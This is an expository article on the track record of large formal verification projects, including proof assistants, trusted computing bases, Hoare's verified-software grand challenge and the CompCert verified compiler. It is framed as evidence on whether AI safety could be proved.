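# The track record of large formal verification projects as evidence for provable AI safety

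## What it means to prove a program correct

Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a computer checking each step, that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Computer scientists have written proofs about programs since 1949, when Alan Turing did one on paper, and have had software to help since the early 1970s. The programs were mostly small until the 2000s, when researchers began to verify whole compilers and operating-system kernels, which took much longer proofs. *QED at Large*, a survey of the field by Ringer, Sergey and colleagues (2020), reports 480,000 lines of specification and proof for one kernel as of 2014.

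A verification has four parts. The *specification* is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what the program must do. The *implementation* is the program itself. The *proof* is an argument that the implementation meets the specification, and the *checker* is a separate program that accepts the proof only if every step follows by a rule of logic. People usually write proofs in a proof assistant such as Isabelle/HOL, Rocq (called Coq until 2025) or Lean. The user types high-level commands, the software searches for the detailed steps, and a small component called the kernel checks the result. The kernel rejects any invalid step, whether it came from a user's mistake or a bug in the search. Other tools, such as Dafny, leave most of the search to an automatic solver.

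Testing runs a program on chosen inputs and checks the outputs. A failed test shows that the program is wrong, but passed tests don't show that it is right, because there are usually too many inputs to try. A function of two 64-bit integers already has 2^128. A proof covers every possible input because it is based on the program's text and doesn't require running it. However, a failed proof is less informative than a failed test. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) points out that a failed proof does not show the program to be incorrect. The tool may just have failed to find the argument, and no tool can decide the question for every program. Engineers therefore change the program, the specification or the proof after each failure and try again, so even verification that its makers describe as automatic takes a good deal of human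 work.

### A sorting routine

A first specification for a routine that sorts lists of whole numbers might require that, for every input, no element of the output is larger than the one after it. A program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no elements out of order. The proof takes about a line, and the checker correctly accepts it, even though the program is useless.

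The missing clause is that the output must be a rearrangement of the input. Writing *f* for the program, the corrected specification is:

> For every list *l*, *f*(*l*) is a rearrangement of *l*, and *f*(*l*) is in order.

The empty-list program now fails on the input [1]. A program that returns its input unchanged satisfies the new clause but not the old one, so the specification needs both.

"Rearrangement" also needs a careful definition. If it meant only that every number in the input occurs in the output and vice versa, a program could turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3]. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026), a paper on a more elaborate sorting method, rules this out by also requiring that each number occur equally often in both lists.

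*Insertion Sort*, a chapter of the online textbook *Software Foundations*, gives a program that does meet the corrected specification. The program uses a helper that inserts a number *x* into a list already in order. If the list is empty, the result is a list containing only *x*. If *x* is no larger than the first element, *x* goes in front. Otherwise the first element stays where it is and the helper inserts *x* into the rest. To sort a list, the program sorts everything after the first element and then inserts the first element into the result. Given [3, 1, 2], it sorts the last two elements to get [1, 2], then inserts 3 to get [1, 2, 3].

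The proof goes through four lemmas, which are intermediate statements proved on the way to the main theorem. Each uses induction: show that the claim holds for the empty list, then show that if it holds for some list it also holds for that list with one more element in front. This is how a finite argument reaches infinitely many inputs. In outline:

1. *Inserting x into a list gives a rearrangement of x followed by that list.* If *x* goes in front, the two lists are identical. If *x* goes further in, the first element *h* stays put, and by the induction assumption what follows it is a rearrangement of *x* and the old remainder. Swapping *h* and *x* finishes the case.
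2. *Sorting a list gives a rearrangement of it.* By assumption this holds for the tail, and by the first lemma inserting the head loses nothing and adds nothing.
3. *Inserting x into a list in order gives a list in order.* If *x* goes in front, it is no larger than its neighbour. If *x* goes further in, *h* is smaller than *x* and no larger than anything in the old remainder, so it can stay at the front, and by assumption the part after it is in order.
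4. *Sorting a list gives a list in order.* The empty list is in order, and by the third lemma every insertion keeps it so.

The two statements about sorting, put together, are the corrected specification.

The wording of a specification also affects how hard the proof is. The textbook gives a second definition of "in order", based on position, under which the element at *i* is no larger than the element at *j* whenever *i* comes before *j*. The two definitions are equivalent, but the third lemma is much harder to prove directly from the positional one. The textbook recommends proving the program correct with the easier definition and then proving the definitions equivalent. The equivalence proof also gives limited reassurance that the specification's author wrote down what they had in mind. *Sort*, the 2020 edition of the same chapter, observes that one can prove that a program satisfies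 its specification but not that the specification is the right one.

### Refinement

A sorting routine is small enough to compare directly with its specification. For a large system, engineers usually write several intermediate descriptions, each more detailed than the last, and prove that every behaviour of the more detailed description is one that the more abstract description allows. Such a proof is called a *refinement*. Huang and colleagues illustrate one way of doing this with a stretch of road under repair, where traffic can flow in only one direction at a time. The abstract description has a few numbers (cars waiting at each end, cars on the road, the maximum the road can hold) and a few events, such as a car entering from the east. That event can occur only if the current direction is east to west, a car is waiting and the road is not full. The engineer proves that no event breaks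 the basic rules, such as the limit on the number of cars on the road. The next description adds traffic lights and a rule that the west light is red when the east light is green, and the engineer proves that the new events follow both the old rules and the new one. The engineer keeps adding detail in this way until the description is close enough to code to translate. A safety property proved for the most abstract description, where it is easy to state, then also holds for the most detailed one, provided every step in between has been proved.

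### What a proof takes on trust

A checked proof establishes that a particular theorem follows from particular assumptions. The *trusted computing base* is everything the proof does not cover that must be right for its conclusion to hold. Ringer and colleagues trace the term to Rushby's 1981 work on computer security, where the aim was to make the security of a whole system depend on only a few of its parts.

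Nearly every project relies on the hardware, because a theorem about a program assumes that the processor carries out instructions as its designers described them. One example is the proof of seL4, a microkernel, which is the smallest core of an operating system and runs with full privileges and keeps other programs apart. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* lists the assumptions behind that proof and mentions that a cosmic ray could change the contents of memory. The proof would still be mathematically valid, but its prediction about the machine would no longer apply.

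The proof checker is also part of the trusted base, so its builders keep the kernel small. Ringer and colleagues cite a 2003 attempt to find out how small a practical checker could be, which produced one with fewer than 2,700 lines. Rechecking proofs with independent kernels also helps. Slides from Lean (2026) list kernels that others have written in Rust and in Lean itself, in addition to the standard C++ kernel.

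A small kernel does not protect a user who bypasses it. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), a post by a code-auditing company, describes a bug that arose this way. Lean can settle a claim by evaluating it inside the logic or by running compiled code and accepting the result. The two methods disagreed on one function that extracts pieces of text. Given a request for one byte at an extremely distant position, the logical definition returned an empty string, while the compiled code returned the entire original. Together, these results imply that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel was sound. Lean's list of the axioms behind the "proof" included an extra one, which amounts to trusting the compiler, but a reader who looked only at the tick marks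 on the screen would have missed it.

The checker can be verified, but only up to a point, because any chain of verification must end in something unverified. Huang and colleagues describe Milawa, a theorem prover that its developers verified in a series of levels, using each level to verify the next. The lowest level has a proof in a different prover, HOL4, but HOL4 has no such proof.

A proof also doesn't cover the ordinary code around the verified part. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from April 2026, reports an attempt to break lean-zip, a data-compression library that AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. An AI agent ran the library on more than 105 million generated inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses, and it found that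 a 156-byte file could crash the library's unverified archive reader. The clean result for the verified code is only partly evidence for the theorems, because the tools looked mainly for crashes and memory errors, and Lean's language rules already exclude many of those. The two bugs are easier to interpret because both were outside what the proofs covered.

That leaves the fit between specification and intention, and here no tool can close the gap. Formal proofs, Trustworthy Systems warn, "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". One of lean-zip's main theorems is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. Taken alone, a "compressor" that leaves every file unchanged would satisfy it, much as the empty list satisfied the first sorting specification. (The library's other proofs cover the compression format itself.)

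Weak specifications occur in practice. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models thousands of formal specifications, asked for programs with proofs, and inspected a sample of the successes by hand. About 9% of the specifications in the sample were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another source. Language models had produced many of those specifications in bulk, so the rate probably doesn't apply to a project that spends years on a single specification.

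Among these weak points, Trustworthy Systems tells readers to worry about the assumptions before the proof, and the software newsletter Computer Things says bugs in the prover are much rarer than every other way verified code goes wrong. These are practitioners' judgements rather than counts of failures, but the lean-zip case fits them.

### What projects prove, and how they count the work

"Verified" covers a wide range of claims. Some projects prove only that a program is free of particular faults, such as dividing by zero or reading memory it should not, and so does not crash for those reasons. Others prove a security property, for instance that one program cannot read another's data without permission. The most ambitious prove *functional correctness*, which means that a program does everything its specification says and nothing else. Proving this also proves many of the weaker claims.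 The seL4 proof, for example, rules out several classes of common programming error. But functional correctness covers only what is in the specification. The sorting theorem above does not mention speed, so it would hold even for a routine too slow to be useful.

Projects are often compared by lines of program code, lines of proof, and *person-years*, each the work of one full-time person for one year. The *proof-to-code ratio* is the number of lines of proof written for each line of program verified. These figures are rough, and two surveys report different ones for the same projects, presumably because they count different things. For the original version of CompCert, a C compiler with a proof, Ringer and colleagues attribute 13% of the lines to the compiler's functionality and 87% to specifications and proofs, a ratio of nearly seven to one. Huang and colleagues, in their table of deployed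 systems, list a ratio of specification to implementation of 1 for the same compiler. For seL4, Ringer and colleagues give around 20 person-years for the initial correctness proofs, while Huang and colleagues give 31.2 for a project that they credit with security properties as well.

Comparisons between projects are even less reliable. Huang and colleagues list 150,000 lines and 250 person-years for software at the Sizewell B nuclear power station, against 105,000 lines and 1.5 person-years for Microsoft's Hyper-V. By these figures, Sizewell B took more than a hundred times as much effort per line. Effort also depends on the property proved and on how much of the code the proof covered, so the difference can't all be attributed to better tools.

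Some researchers hope to prove theorems of this kind about advanced AI systems, replacing "the output is in order" from the sorting example with a bound on the harm a system can do. The software projects come up in that debate because they are the main experience anyone has of writing machine-checked proofs about large systems and then using those systems. Bursuc and colleagues write that verification remains niche because it takes much more human work than programming, and they expect AI to reduce that work dramatically. But a proof that takes less work would still rely on a trusted base, including working hardware and a specification that matches its author's intent. How far reducing the work would help depends on what took up the person-years in earlier projects and on where their systems failed.

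## Hoare's challenge to verify a million lines of code, 2003 to 2022

In 1969 Jim King, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed a tool that would try to prove automatically that a program meets its specification. The programmer writes assertions, which are statements that should hold at particular points in the program. The tool works out what must be true for each assertion to follow from the one before it, and passes these statements, called verification conditions, to a theorem prover. Suppose the first assertion is that the whole number *x* is at least 0, the next instruction adds 1 to *x*, and the assertion after it is that *x* is greater than 0. The verification condition is that *x* + 1 > 0 whenever *x* ≥ 0. This condition is easy to prove, but a large program generates many conditions, and the provers of the time could not handle them. Researchers gave up on the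 idea during the 1970s.

In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that people would not come to trust program proofs. Mathematicians come to trust a published proof by reading it, explaining it to colleagues and using the result in their own work, which helps them find mistakes. A proof about a program, they argued, would be so long and full of trivial steps that nobody would want to read it, so it would never go through this process.

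Machine checking answers this argument fairly well. If a small program has checked every step of a long proof, nobody has to read the proof, and sceptics can examine the small program instead. Hoare, Misra and colleagues (2007) rely on this in *The Verified Software Initiative* when they describe belief in a verified program as "as close to mathematical certainty as we can get".

But De Millo, Lipton and Perlis also argued that what people want from a program is informal, while a specification is formal, so the step from one to the other must be informal. No checker can close this gap between intention and specification. Hoare and colleagues concede the point, though they think writing requirements formally makes them clearer. The software engineer Michael Jackson raised a related difficulty in a response to Hoare's challenge. A specification for a system that acts on the physical world depends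 on a formal description of that world, and he considered any such description "inevitably imperfect".

### The proposal of 2003

Tony Hoare, the inventor of the Quicksort algorithm and by then a researcher at Microsoft, revived King's idea in January 2003. Hoare, in *The Verifying Compiler*, presented it as an example of a "grand challenge", a goal to which a large part of a research community commits itself and which might take a thousand person-years. A verifying compiler checks the programs it compiles against their assertions. It does not itself need a proof. (CompCert is the reverse: its makers proved the compiler correct, but it doesn't check whether the programs it compiles do what their authors wanted.)

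Hoare set seventeen tests for a grand challenge. Some concern its appeal, such as whether the public would understand it. Others are more useful for judging what happened later. The challenge must have "a clear measure of success or failure, which can be applied at any time". Researchers must understand why earlier attempts failed and be able to overcome the causes. The work must divide into intermediate goals, and it should bring some benefit even if the whole project fails. Hoare also listed past challenges with their outcomes, including the moon landing (accomplished), curing cancer within ten years (failed) and the verifying compiler ("abandoned in 1970s").

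Hoare argued that verification was worth trying again because most of the old obstacles had shrunk. Early computers were too slow for the proofs, and manufacturers kept their source code secret and replaced it often, so there was little reason to verify it. By 2003, millions of people depended on stable open-source programs that anyone could study. Solvers for logical formulas had improved greatly, and machines were large enough to run several proof tools together.

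For Hoare, success would mean a verifying compiler available as a standard part of some widely used set of programming tools. Its developers would have tested it on millions of lines of open-source code, mostly for properties such as structural soundness and security, with more thorough verification of the critical parts. He looked forward to ordinary commercial software that had an 80% chance of needing no correction in its first ten years. He also saw that the plan might fail on existing code. Many proofs would fail because nobody had written down an obvious assumption, and some genuine errors would be too rare to be worth fixing.

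### A million lines, then three outputs

Within two years the compiler had become part of a much larger plan. In *Verified software*, Hoare and Misra (2005) proposed an international project to verify one million lines of code, which they expected to take more than ten years and over a thousand person-years of skilled work. A bit more than half the effort would go to verifying programs, a bit less than half to tools, and a small percentage to theory. The results would go into a public repository of hundreds of programs, each between 1,000 and 100,000 lines long. Candidates included smart-card software, a compiler, an embedded operating system and perhaps parts of the Apache web server. They argued that software errors cost the economy many times more each year than the entire project would.

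They planned to start the main project perhaps five years later, after some pilot studies, and to run it in three phases of about five years each. Researchers would first collect specifications and connect existing tools, then integrate the tools more closely. They would verify most of the large programs, and therefore most of the million lines, only in the last phase.

The target was less strict than it sounds, because Hoare and Misra allowed levels of verification ranging from a proof that a program avoids one particular fault, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, to total functional correctness. Specifications could be partial. They intended to raise each program's level of verification over time and to track several measures besides the line count, including the size of the largest verified program and the range of applications.

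By April 2007 the project was called the Verified Software Initiative and had a manifesto. In it Hoare and colleagues undertook to attempt three things over the next fifteen years:

1. a comprehensive theory of programming that covers the features needed for practical, reliable programs;
2. a coherent set of tools that automates the theory and can handle industrial software;
3. a collection of realistic verified programs that could replace unverified ones already in service, and stay verified as they changed.

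The manifesto does not specify a number of lines, which made the formal commitment harder to test, even though Hoare had made testability a requirement. Shankar, one of the manifesto's authors, still gave the goal as a million or more lines in a set of slides titled *The Verified Software Initiative*. The manifesto's authors wrote that the project "may well fail", but they thought the incremental improvements alone would justify the cost.

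### The pilot projects

The British part of the effort organised much of the practical work. It was called GC6 because it was the sixth of seven grand challenges that British computer scientists had drawn from 109 proposals. GC6's *Pilot Projects* (2007) gives criteria that two NASA researchers, Rajeev Joshi and Gerard Holzmann, had suggested for choosing a pilot. Testing and code review should be inadequate for the chosen system, a dedicated team should be able to finish the pilot in two or three years, and success should matter to people outside the field.

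The first pilot was Mondex, a smart card that held electronic cash. NatWest, a British bank, had developed it in the 1990s, and its main requirement was that nobody could counterfeit the money, even by cutting the power halfway through a payment. The original team had proved this by hand. GC6's *Status 2006* (2006) describes a 20-page security policy, a 60-page description of the payment protocol, about 200 pages of proof that the protocol satisfies the policy, and another 100 pages deriving the rules used in the proof. One part of the proof could not be completed, which exposed a flaw in a secondary protocol that the designers then corrected. Outside evaluators also found an assumption that the team had not proved.

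In the 1990s the team had considered machine-checking a proof of this size too expensive. The pilot, which began in January 2006, tested whether it still was. Eight groups tried, each with a different method. Some, whom GC6 calls the Archaeologists, kept the original documents as intact as possible, because a proof about a convenient new model might not apply to the real card. The Technologists wanted to use the best current tools, which could not read the original notation, so they translated the models or wrote new ones. Almost all the methods achieved a similar degree of automation for similar effort. Machine-checking the original proofs came to about 10% of the original development cost, so it was no longer too expensive. *Verification Challenges* (Woodcock 2019), a retrospective by GC6's convenor, lists eighteen methods that had been applied to Mondex by then. The pilot was a good test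 of the tools but added little to the count of verified code, because the original theorem concerned a design rather than the program on the card.

The file-store pilot began with a suggestion to verify the Linux kernel. Joshi and Holzmann proposed a smaller target, a file system for spacecraft flash memory that would have to survive sudden power loss and worn-out memory. Early results included a machine-checked model of the memory hardware and a verified specification of the file system's interface. Other groups checked parts of existing file systems. This work covered parts of the problem in different notations and had not yet produced a file system that NASA could fly.

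For the pacemaker, Boston Scientific published the specification of an older model, and researchers could submit anything from formal requirements to complete software. Students built a hardware platform for it. Teams produced formal models and proved that their specifications were consistent, which means only that the requirements don't contradict one another.

Tokeneer gave the best data of any pilot on finished code. It controls the door to a secure room using smart cards and fingerprints, and the British company Praxis built it for the US National Security Agency in 260 person-days. The security-critical part has 9,939 lines. By 2009, five years after delivery, people had found five defects, one of which was harmless unreachable code. In the most serious, the program multiplied a number from a settings file by ten before checking its size. A large enough number would overflow and crash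 the program, possibly with the door open. Praxis had left this kind of overflow out of its proofs because the tools then handled it poorly. A reader found another defect, a wrong logical connective, after browsing the code for less than an hour.

Researchers later tested Tokeneer against its purpose of preventing accidental unauthorised entry and found nine anomalies. In one, a security officer changes the closing time but forgets to delete the old settings file from the disk, so the system loads the old file and lets people in after hours. Tokeneer still had very few defects for so little work, a better result than most software achieves. But some of the remaining defects arose in turning informal requirements into a specification, a step that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had said no proof could cover.

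### Verisoft

Germany's Verisoft project, which the federal research ministry began funding in 2003, was separate from the challenge but had much the same goal. It aimed to verify a whole computer system from the processor up, including the compiler, the operating system and an application, so that no layer depended on an unverified one below it. The researchers made this feasible by designing much of the system themselves, including the processor and a simplified version of the C programming language.

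A successor project, Verisoft XT, set out to verify Hyper-V, a commercial Microsoft hypervisor, which is a program that lets several operating systems share one machine. According to Woodcock, 100,000 of its 105,000 lines are in C, and Microsoft had written them for speed rather than ease of proof. Hyper-V was also one of the challenge's pilot projects. The team annotated the C code with assertions, and a tool called VCC turned them into verification conditions for an automatic solver, Z3. Nobody wrote proofs by hand, and the team could guide the tool only by adding annotations. This was close to what King had imagined, applied to a large program.

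The project ended in 2010, unfinished. Ernie Cohen, Wolfgang Paul and Sabine Schmaltz wrote in 2013 that the researchers had verified crucial parts of the code but were still far from an overall theory, even on paper, of what it meant for such a hypervisor to be correct. Hyper-V's line count is therefore the amount of code the project aimed to verify, not the amount it verified. Cyberagentur's *OevIT Vorstudien Los 1 Software* (2026), a study for the German government's cybersecurity research agency, names Verisoft among past attempts to verify whole systems and calls scaling verification to that level "still an open question".

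### Who paid

The challenge appears never to have had its own budget. According to Woodcock, the British committee that chose the grand challenges ruled out any discussion of funding and agreed that the challenges would get no priority over other research. Notes from SRI International's 2005 *Workshop on The Verification Grand Challenge* describe a project modelled on the Human Genome Project but not needing its "massive funds". This was a strange assumption, because the plan called for a thousand person-years of skilled work.

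The US National Science Foundation and its British counterpart, EPSRC, paid for meetings, and the American foundation supported work on the manifesto, but Hoare and colleagues wrote in 2007 that funding agencies had yet to make the long-term commitment the project needed. Seven of the Mondex groups had agreed to work for a year without funding, and GC6 reports that EPSRC rejected a proposal for a joint network with China. Individual groups had grants for their own research, but nobody could assign them to a shared plan. Woodcock began his list of lessons from the first fifteen years with the need for active champions, and said that this had to be their day job.

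This makes the outcome weak evidence about what a fully funded project could have done. It better shows how hard it was to fund one, even with a famous scientist in charge and software errors estimated to cost tens of billions of dollars a year.

### How the three outputs turned out

The 2005 plan had called for one unified theory covering nearly all features of present and foreseeable programming languages, but researchers did not produce one. They did develop good theories for many separate features of programming, and Müller and Shankar's *The First Fifteen Years of the Verified Software Project* (2021) cites work on concurrent programs, memory shared by several processors, and cryptographic code. In 2019 Woodcock still listed unification as research to be done, along with better theories for robots and other machines that combine software with physical parts.

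The tools did better. Many verifiers came to share Z3, a solver that Microsoft researchers published in 2008, and Woodcock counted 5,000 citations of it by 2019. Sharing a solver is one form of the integration that Hoare wanted. But the citation count overstates Z3's effect on verification, because people also use it for other work, such as generating test inputs that expose security bugs. The tools built on the solver remained separate, with their own languages and ways of writing specifications. Hoare and his co-authors had named this as the main scientific risk in 2007, warning that programs might vary too much for any single tool to serve them all.

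The collection of verified programs is the hardest of the three to score. Realistic verified programs exist. CompCert and the seL4 kernel are the best known, and Müller and Shankar's bibliography also includes a file system that recovers correctly from crashes and several verified distributed systems. Some can replace unverified programs, as the manifesto required. But individual teams built and maintained them, and the central repository never became the measure of progress that its founders intended. GC6's pages announcing that work on the repository had begun were last updated in December 2007.

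Hoare's more specific hopes from 2003 fared worse. Commercial software still needs frequent corrections, and programmers do not routinely use a compiler that proves their programs correct.

### Whether anyone reached a million lines

No one seems to have declared the million lines reached. Woodcock's retrospective includes a list of "integers for impact" but no count of verified lines. He lists awards, fellowships, 11 conferences, 190,000 downloads of their papers, and the £2.3 billion that the British government raised from a mobile-phone spectrum auction in 2013. Auction software was one of the pilots, but the £2.3 billion is the price of the spectrum and doesn't measure what verification contributed.

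The manifesto's fifteen-year period ended in April 2022. That year the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge held a six-week programme on verified software. Shankar (2022), in *The Verified Software Programme*, reported that it "lays the foundation for a rigorous science" of specifying and building software, and did not mention a million lines. An international working group, IFIP WG 1.9/2.15, still aims to produce the manifesto's three outputs. It lists no meetings between July 2018 and October 2024, but it has met every year since, most recently in April 2026.

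Whether the world has a million lines of verified code depends on what one counts. Under the 2005 rules, a program could qualify with a machine-checked proof that it avoids a single kind of error. Code from projects outside the challenge could also qualify if it went into the repository and passed a mechanical check there. The total under these rules might well pass a million, since a handful of large industrial programs would be enough. GC6's *Introduction* sets a much higher standard, requiring precise external specifications, complete internal ones, and machine-checked proofs of correctness. Few large programs meet it, so the total would be far smaller. Nobody kept a count under either standard, so the challenge failed Hoare's own requirement of a measure that one could apply at any time.

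### What the challenge caused

The challenge produced the meetings, the conference series and the machine-checked versions of Mondex. By June 2008 the pilots had led to more than 80 publications, according to *VC Open Problems, ACL2, and Z/Eves* (2009). The challenge also gave researchers shared problems on which to compare their tools. These results were useful and required few resources.

Most of the verified systems began outside Hoare's initiative. Mondex's designers finished their proof years before his proposal, and Praxis delivered Tokeneer to the National Security Agency in 2004, well before it became a pilot project. The hypervisor work began inside Microsoft. Woodcock also lists the winners of Microsoft's Verified Software Milestone Award, including CompCert, but an award recognises completed work. He traces industrial use back through the initiative to early program logic, and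 contrasts nine organisations that used formal methods in 2002 with about fifty in 2019. The growth may be real, although the earlier list is openly incomplete. It doesn't show how much the initiative contributed, because computers and solvers were also improving over those years. Hoare's influence on colleagues at Microsoft may have mattered a good deal, but nobody can separate its effect from those of other causes.

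CompCert and seL4 were under way by 2005, two years before the manifesto. Each had its own funding and a small team that worked for years to prove a single theorem about one program.

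## CompCert, a C compiler with a proof, 2005 to 2026

CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code in a language such as C into instructions that a processor can run. Most compilers also optimise the program, removing useless calculations and reorganising the rest so that it runs faster. They rewrite the program many times, and a mistake in any step can change what it does, an error called a miscompilation. Often the compiler gives no warning, and the programmer ends up with a faulty program from correct source code.

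*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a bug in a version of GCC, a widely used free compiler, that came with Ubuntu Linux. A function that tests whether 1 is greater than 255 should return 0, for "no", but GCC turned it into machine code that returned 1.

Testers run the compiled program, so they may notice the compiler's errors as well as errors in the source code. Almost all proofs concern only the source code, so a single miscompilation can make the compiled program violate what was proved. *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (Leroy, 2009) describes how makers of safety-critical software dealt with compiler errors by switching off all optimisation and reviewing the assembly code, a readable form of the machine instructions, by hand. This was expensive and made programs slow. Switching off optimisation also didn't prevent every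 miscompilation. Yang and colleagues found two miscompilation errors in GCC and nine in LLVM, another major compiler, that occur even with optimisation off.

Xavier Leroy's team at Inria, France's national institute for computer science, proved the compiler correct so that users would not have to check its output for each program. The first published proof of a compiler dates from 1967 and covered only arithmetic expressions. Course slides from IRISA, a French research institute, give an example of such a proof for a machine that keeps its numbers in a stack. To compile *a* + *b*, the compiler outputs the code for *a*, the code for *b*, and then an instruction that replaces the top two numbers with their sum. The theorem is that running the code for any expression puts its value on top of the stack and leaves the rest of the stack unchanged. By induction, the code for *a* puts the value of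 *a* on the stack, the code for *b* puts the value of *b* above it, and the last instruction replaces both with their sum. CompCert extends this kind of argument to most of the C language and to real processors.

Compilers suit verification unusually well because they are, as Leroy (2011) writes in *Verifying a compiler*, "complicated programs with a simple specification". The compiled code should behave as the source code does, and few other large programs can be specified in one sentence.

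### The theorem

Leroy first defines a program's observable *behaviour*, which records whether the program ends, runs for ever or "goes wrong", together with the sequence of its inputs and outputs. A program goes wrong when it does something the C standard leaves undefined ("undefined behaviour"), such as dividing by zero or writing past the end of an array. In what follows, *S* is the source program, *C* is the compiled program, and *S* ⇓ *B* means that *S* can run with behaviour *B*.

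Requiring *S* and *C* to have exactly the same behaviours would be too strict. *CompCert* (Leroy, Blazy and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a program that adds the results of two functions, one of which prints "f" and the other "g". The C standard doesn't fix which function runs first, so the output may be "fg" or "gf", and a compiler may produce a program that always prints the same one. CompCert's version always prints "gf". A compiler may also remove a fault. If a program writes to the third element of a two-element array and never uses the array again, CompCert can delete the write, and the compiled program then ends normally.

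The theorem leaves room for both:

> If the compiler turns *S* into *C* without reporting an error, and *S* cannot go wrong, then *S* allows every behaviour of *C*.

In symbols, with Comp for the compiler:

> Comp(*S*) = OK(*C*) and *S* safe ⟹ for every *B*, (*C* ⇓ *B* ⟹ *S* ⇓ *B*)

This is a refinement, with the source program as the abstract description. The team proved the opposite direction, that if *S* runs with behaviour *B*, and *B* does not go wrong, then *C* also runs with *B*. This direction is easier because the proof can follow the source program step by step and show that the compiled program matches it. The two statements are equivalent when each program has only one behaviour for given inputs, because *C*'s only behaviour is then one that *S* allows.

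As with any refinement, a specification of behaviour that someone has proved for *S* then holds for *C* too.

The theorem applies only when compilation succeeds and the source program has no undefined behaviour. As Leroy points out, a compiler that reported an error for every program would satisfy it and be useless. To deal with undefined behaviour, AbsInt's *The structure of CompCert* describes pairing the compiler with Astrée, an analyser from the same German company, which reports every possible fault of this kind but also raises some false alarms. Like the sorting theorem, CompCert's doesn't cover speed.

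### A simulation proof for two lines of code

In 2009 CompCert translated a program in 14 passes, with eight intermediate languages between C and assembly code. By 2016 it had 20 passes and 11 intermediate languages. Each of these languages has its own formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what its programs do. The team proved each pass separately, and the proofs combine into a proof of the whole translation.

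Register allocation is a good pass to look at closely. A program can have any number of variables, but a processor has only a few registers, the storage slots it can reach fastest. The pass decides which variable goes in which register, and moves variables to memory if the registers run out. Take these two lines:

```
y = x + 1
z = y * 2
```

Suppose the program then outputs `z` and stops. It never needs `x` after the first line or `y` after the second, so all three variables can share one register, `r`:

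```
r = r + 1
r = r * 2
```

Leroy uses a *simulation* to prove that the two versions behave alike. He defines when a state of the original program matches a state of the compiled one, then shows that if the states match before a step, they match after it.

The definition that works requires a variable to have the same value as its register only while the variable is *live*, meaning that the program may still read its current value. Requiring this of every variable would fail here, because if `x` starts at 5, then after the first line `x` is still 5 while `r` is 6.

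| Point in the program | Live variable | Original | Compiled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the first line | `x` | `x` = 5 | `r` = 5 |
| After the first line | `y` | `y` = 6 | `r` = 6 |
| After the second line | `z` | `z` = 12 | `r` = 12 |

Both programs output the same number for any `x`, not only in the table's example. Suppose `x` equals `r` before the first line. The original program then puts `x` + 1 in `y`, and the compiled program puts the same value, `r` + 1, in `r`. Only `y` is live now, so the states match. The same reasoning applies to the second line.

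The real proof treats every kind of instruction like this, including memory access, branches and function calls. Leroy describes that part as routine once the right definition of matching is in place. In other passes, he found many translations that textbooks consider obvious "surprisingly tricky" to prove. By 2016 the compiler had 15 such simulation proofs. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) takes about 80 pages to describe the compiler's later stages alone.

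### Checking the answer instead of proving the method

The simulation above took the choice of registers as given. Two variables that are live at the same time usually need different registers, so choosing registers amounts to colouring a graph in which neighbours must have different colours. Good methods for this are intricate and would be hard to prove correct.

Leroy's team left the colouring routine unverified and instead proved the correctness of a small checker that runs after it. The checker tests that conflicting variables have different registers, that no variable has a register that is unavailable to it, and that integers and floating-point numbers are in registers of the right type. If a test fails, compilation stops.

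Suppose the second line of the example were `z = y * x`. Then `x` and `y` would both be live after the first line. Without the checker, if a faulty routine gave `r` to both, the compiled program would calculate 6 × 6 = 36 instead of 6 × 5 = 30. The checker would find the conflict and reject the allocation.

In general, a verified checker comes with a proof that

> for every *S* and *C*, Validate(*S*, *C*) = true ⟹ *C* preserves the behaviour of *S*.

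When the checker is proved correct, an untrusted translator gives the same guarantee as a verified one, because the checker rejects any wrong output. It may also reject correct output, and the user then gets an error message instead of a program. The method saves work only when the checker is much simpler than the code whose output it checks, as it is for graph colouring. In version 2.0, released in June 2013, the developers rebuilt the register allocator around this method.

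### Size and effort

Leroy reported in 2009 that the proof had taken about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq, leaving out blank lines and comments. This covered the translation from Clight, a large subset of C, to assembly code for the PowerPC, a processor common in aircraft. The compiler itself made up 14% of the lines, the definitions of the languages 10% and the proof 76%. That is about five and a half lines of proof for each line of compiler. (The ratio of nearly seven that Ringer and colleagues give also counts specifications.)

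Leroy and colleagues gave the better-known figures, 100,000 lines of Coq and six person-years, in 2016. By then CompCert accepted almost all of the 1999 version of C, produced code for three families of processors and had more optimisations. These totals are cumulative. Person-years had doubled since the earlier figures and lines had more than doubled, although the later line count may include comments. The 2016 figures predate the 64-bit and RISC-V versions of 2017. Researchers have since used lemmas from CompCert's proof to test language models that write proofs.

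CompCert and its proof took only six person-years, partly because the team wrote a new compiler in Coq's own programming language, designed so that they could reason about it, instead of verifying an existing one such as GCC. Leroy calls the result "unremarkable" as a compiler, built from textbook methods of the early 1990s. The code it produced was fast enough for the intended users. On PowerPC and ARM processors, code from the 2016 version ran at least twice as fast as GCC's unoptimised code and about 20% slower than GCC's code at a high level of optimisation.

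### The Csmith study

Yang and colleagues spent three years testing CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool they had built to generate random C programs. Each program prints a single number calculated from the final values of its variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran each compiled version and compared the numbers. If one compiler's number differed from the majority's, that compiler was probably wrong.

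The method works only if every test program has a single correct result. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 more cases in which the compiler may choose what to do. A program that depends on any of these could give different results under different compilers even if none of them has a bug. Csmith therefore analyses each piece of code as it generates it, discards unsafe pieces and adds run-time checks.

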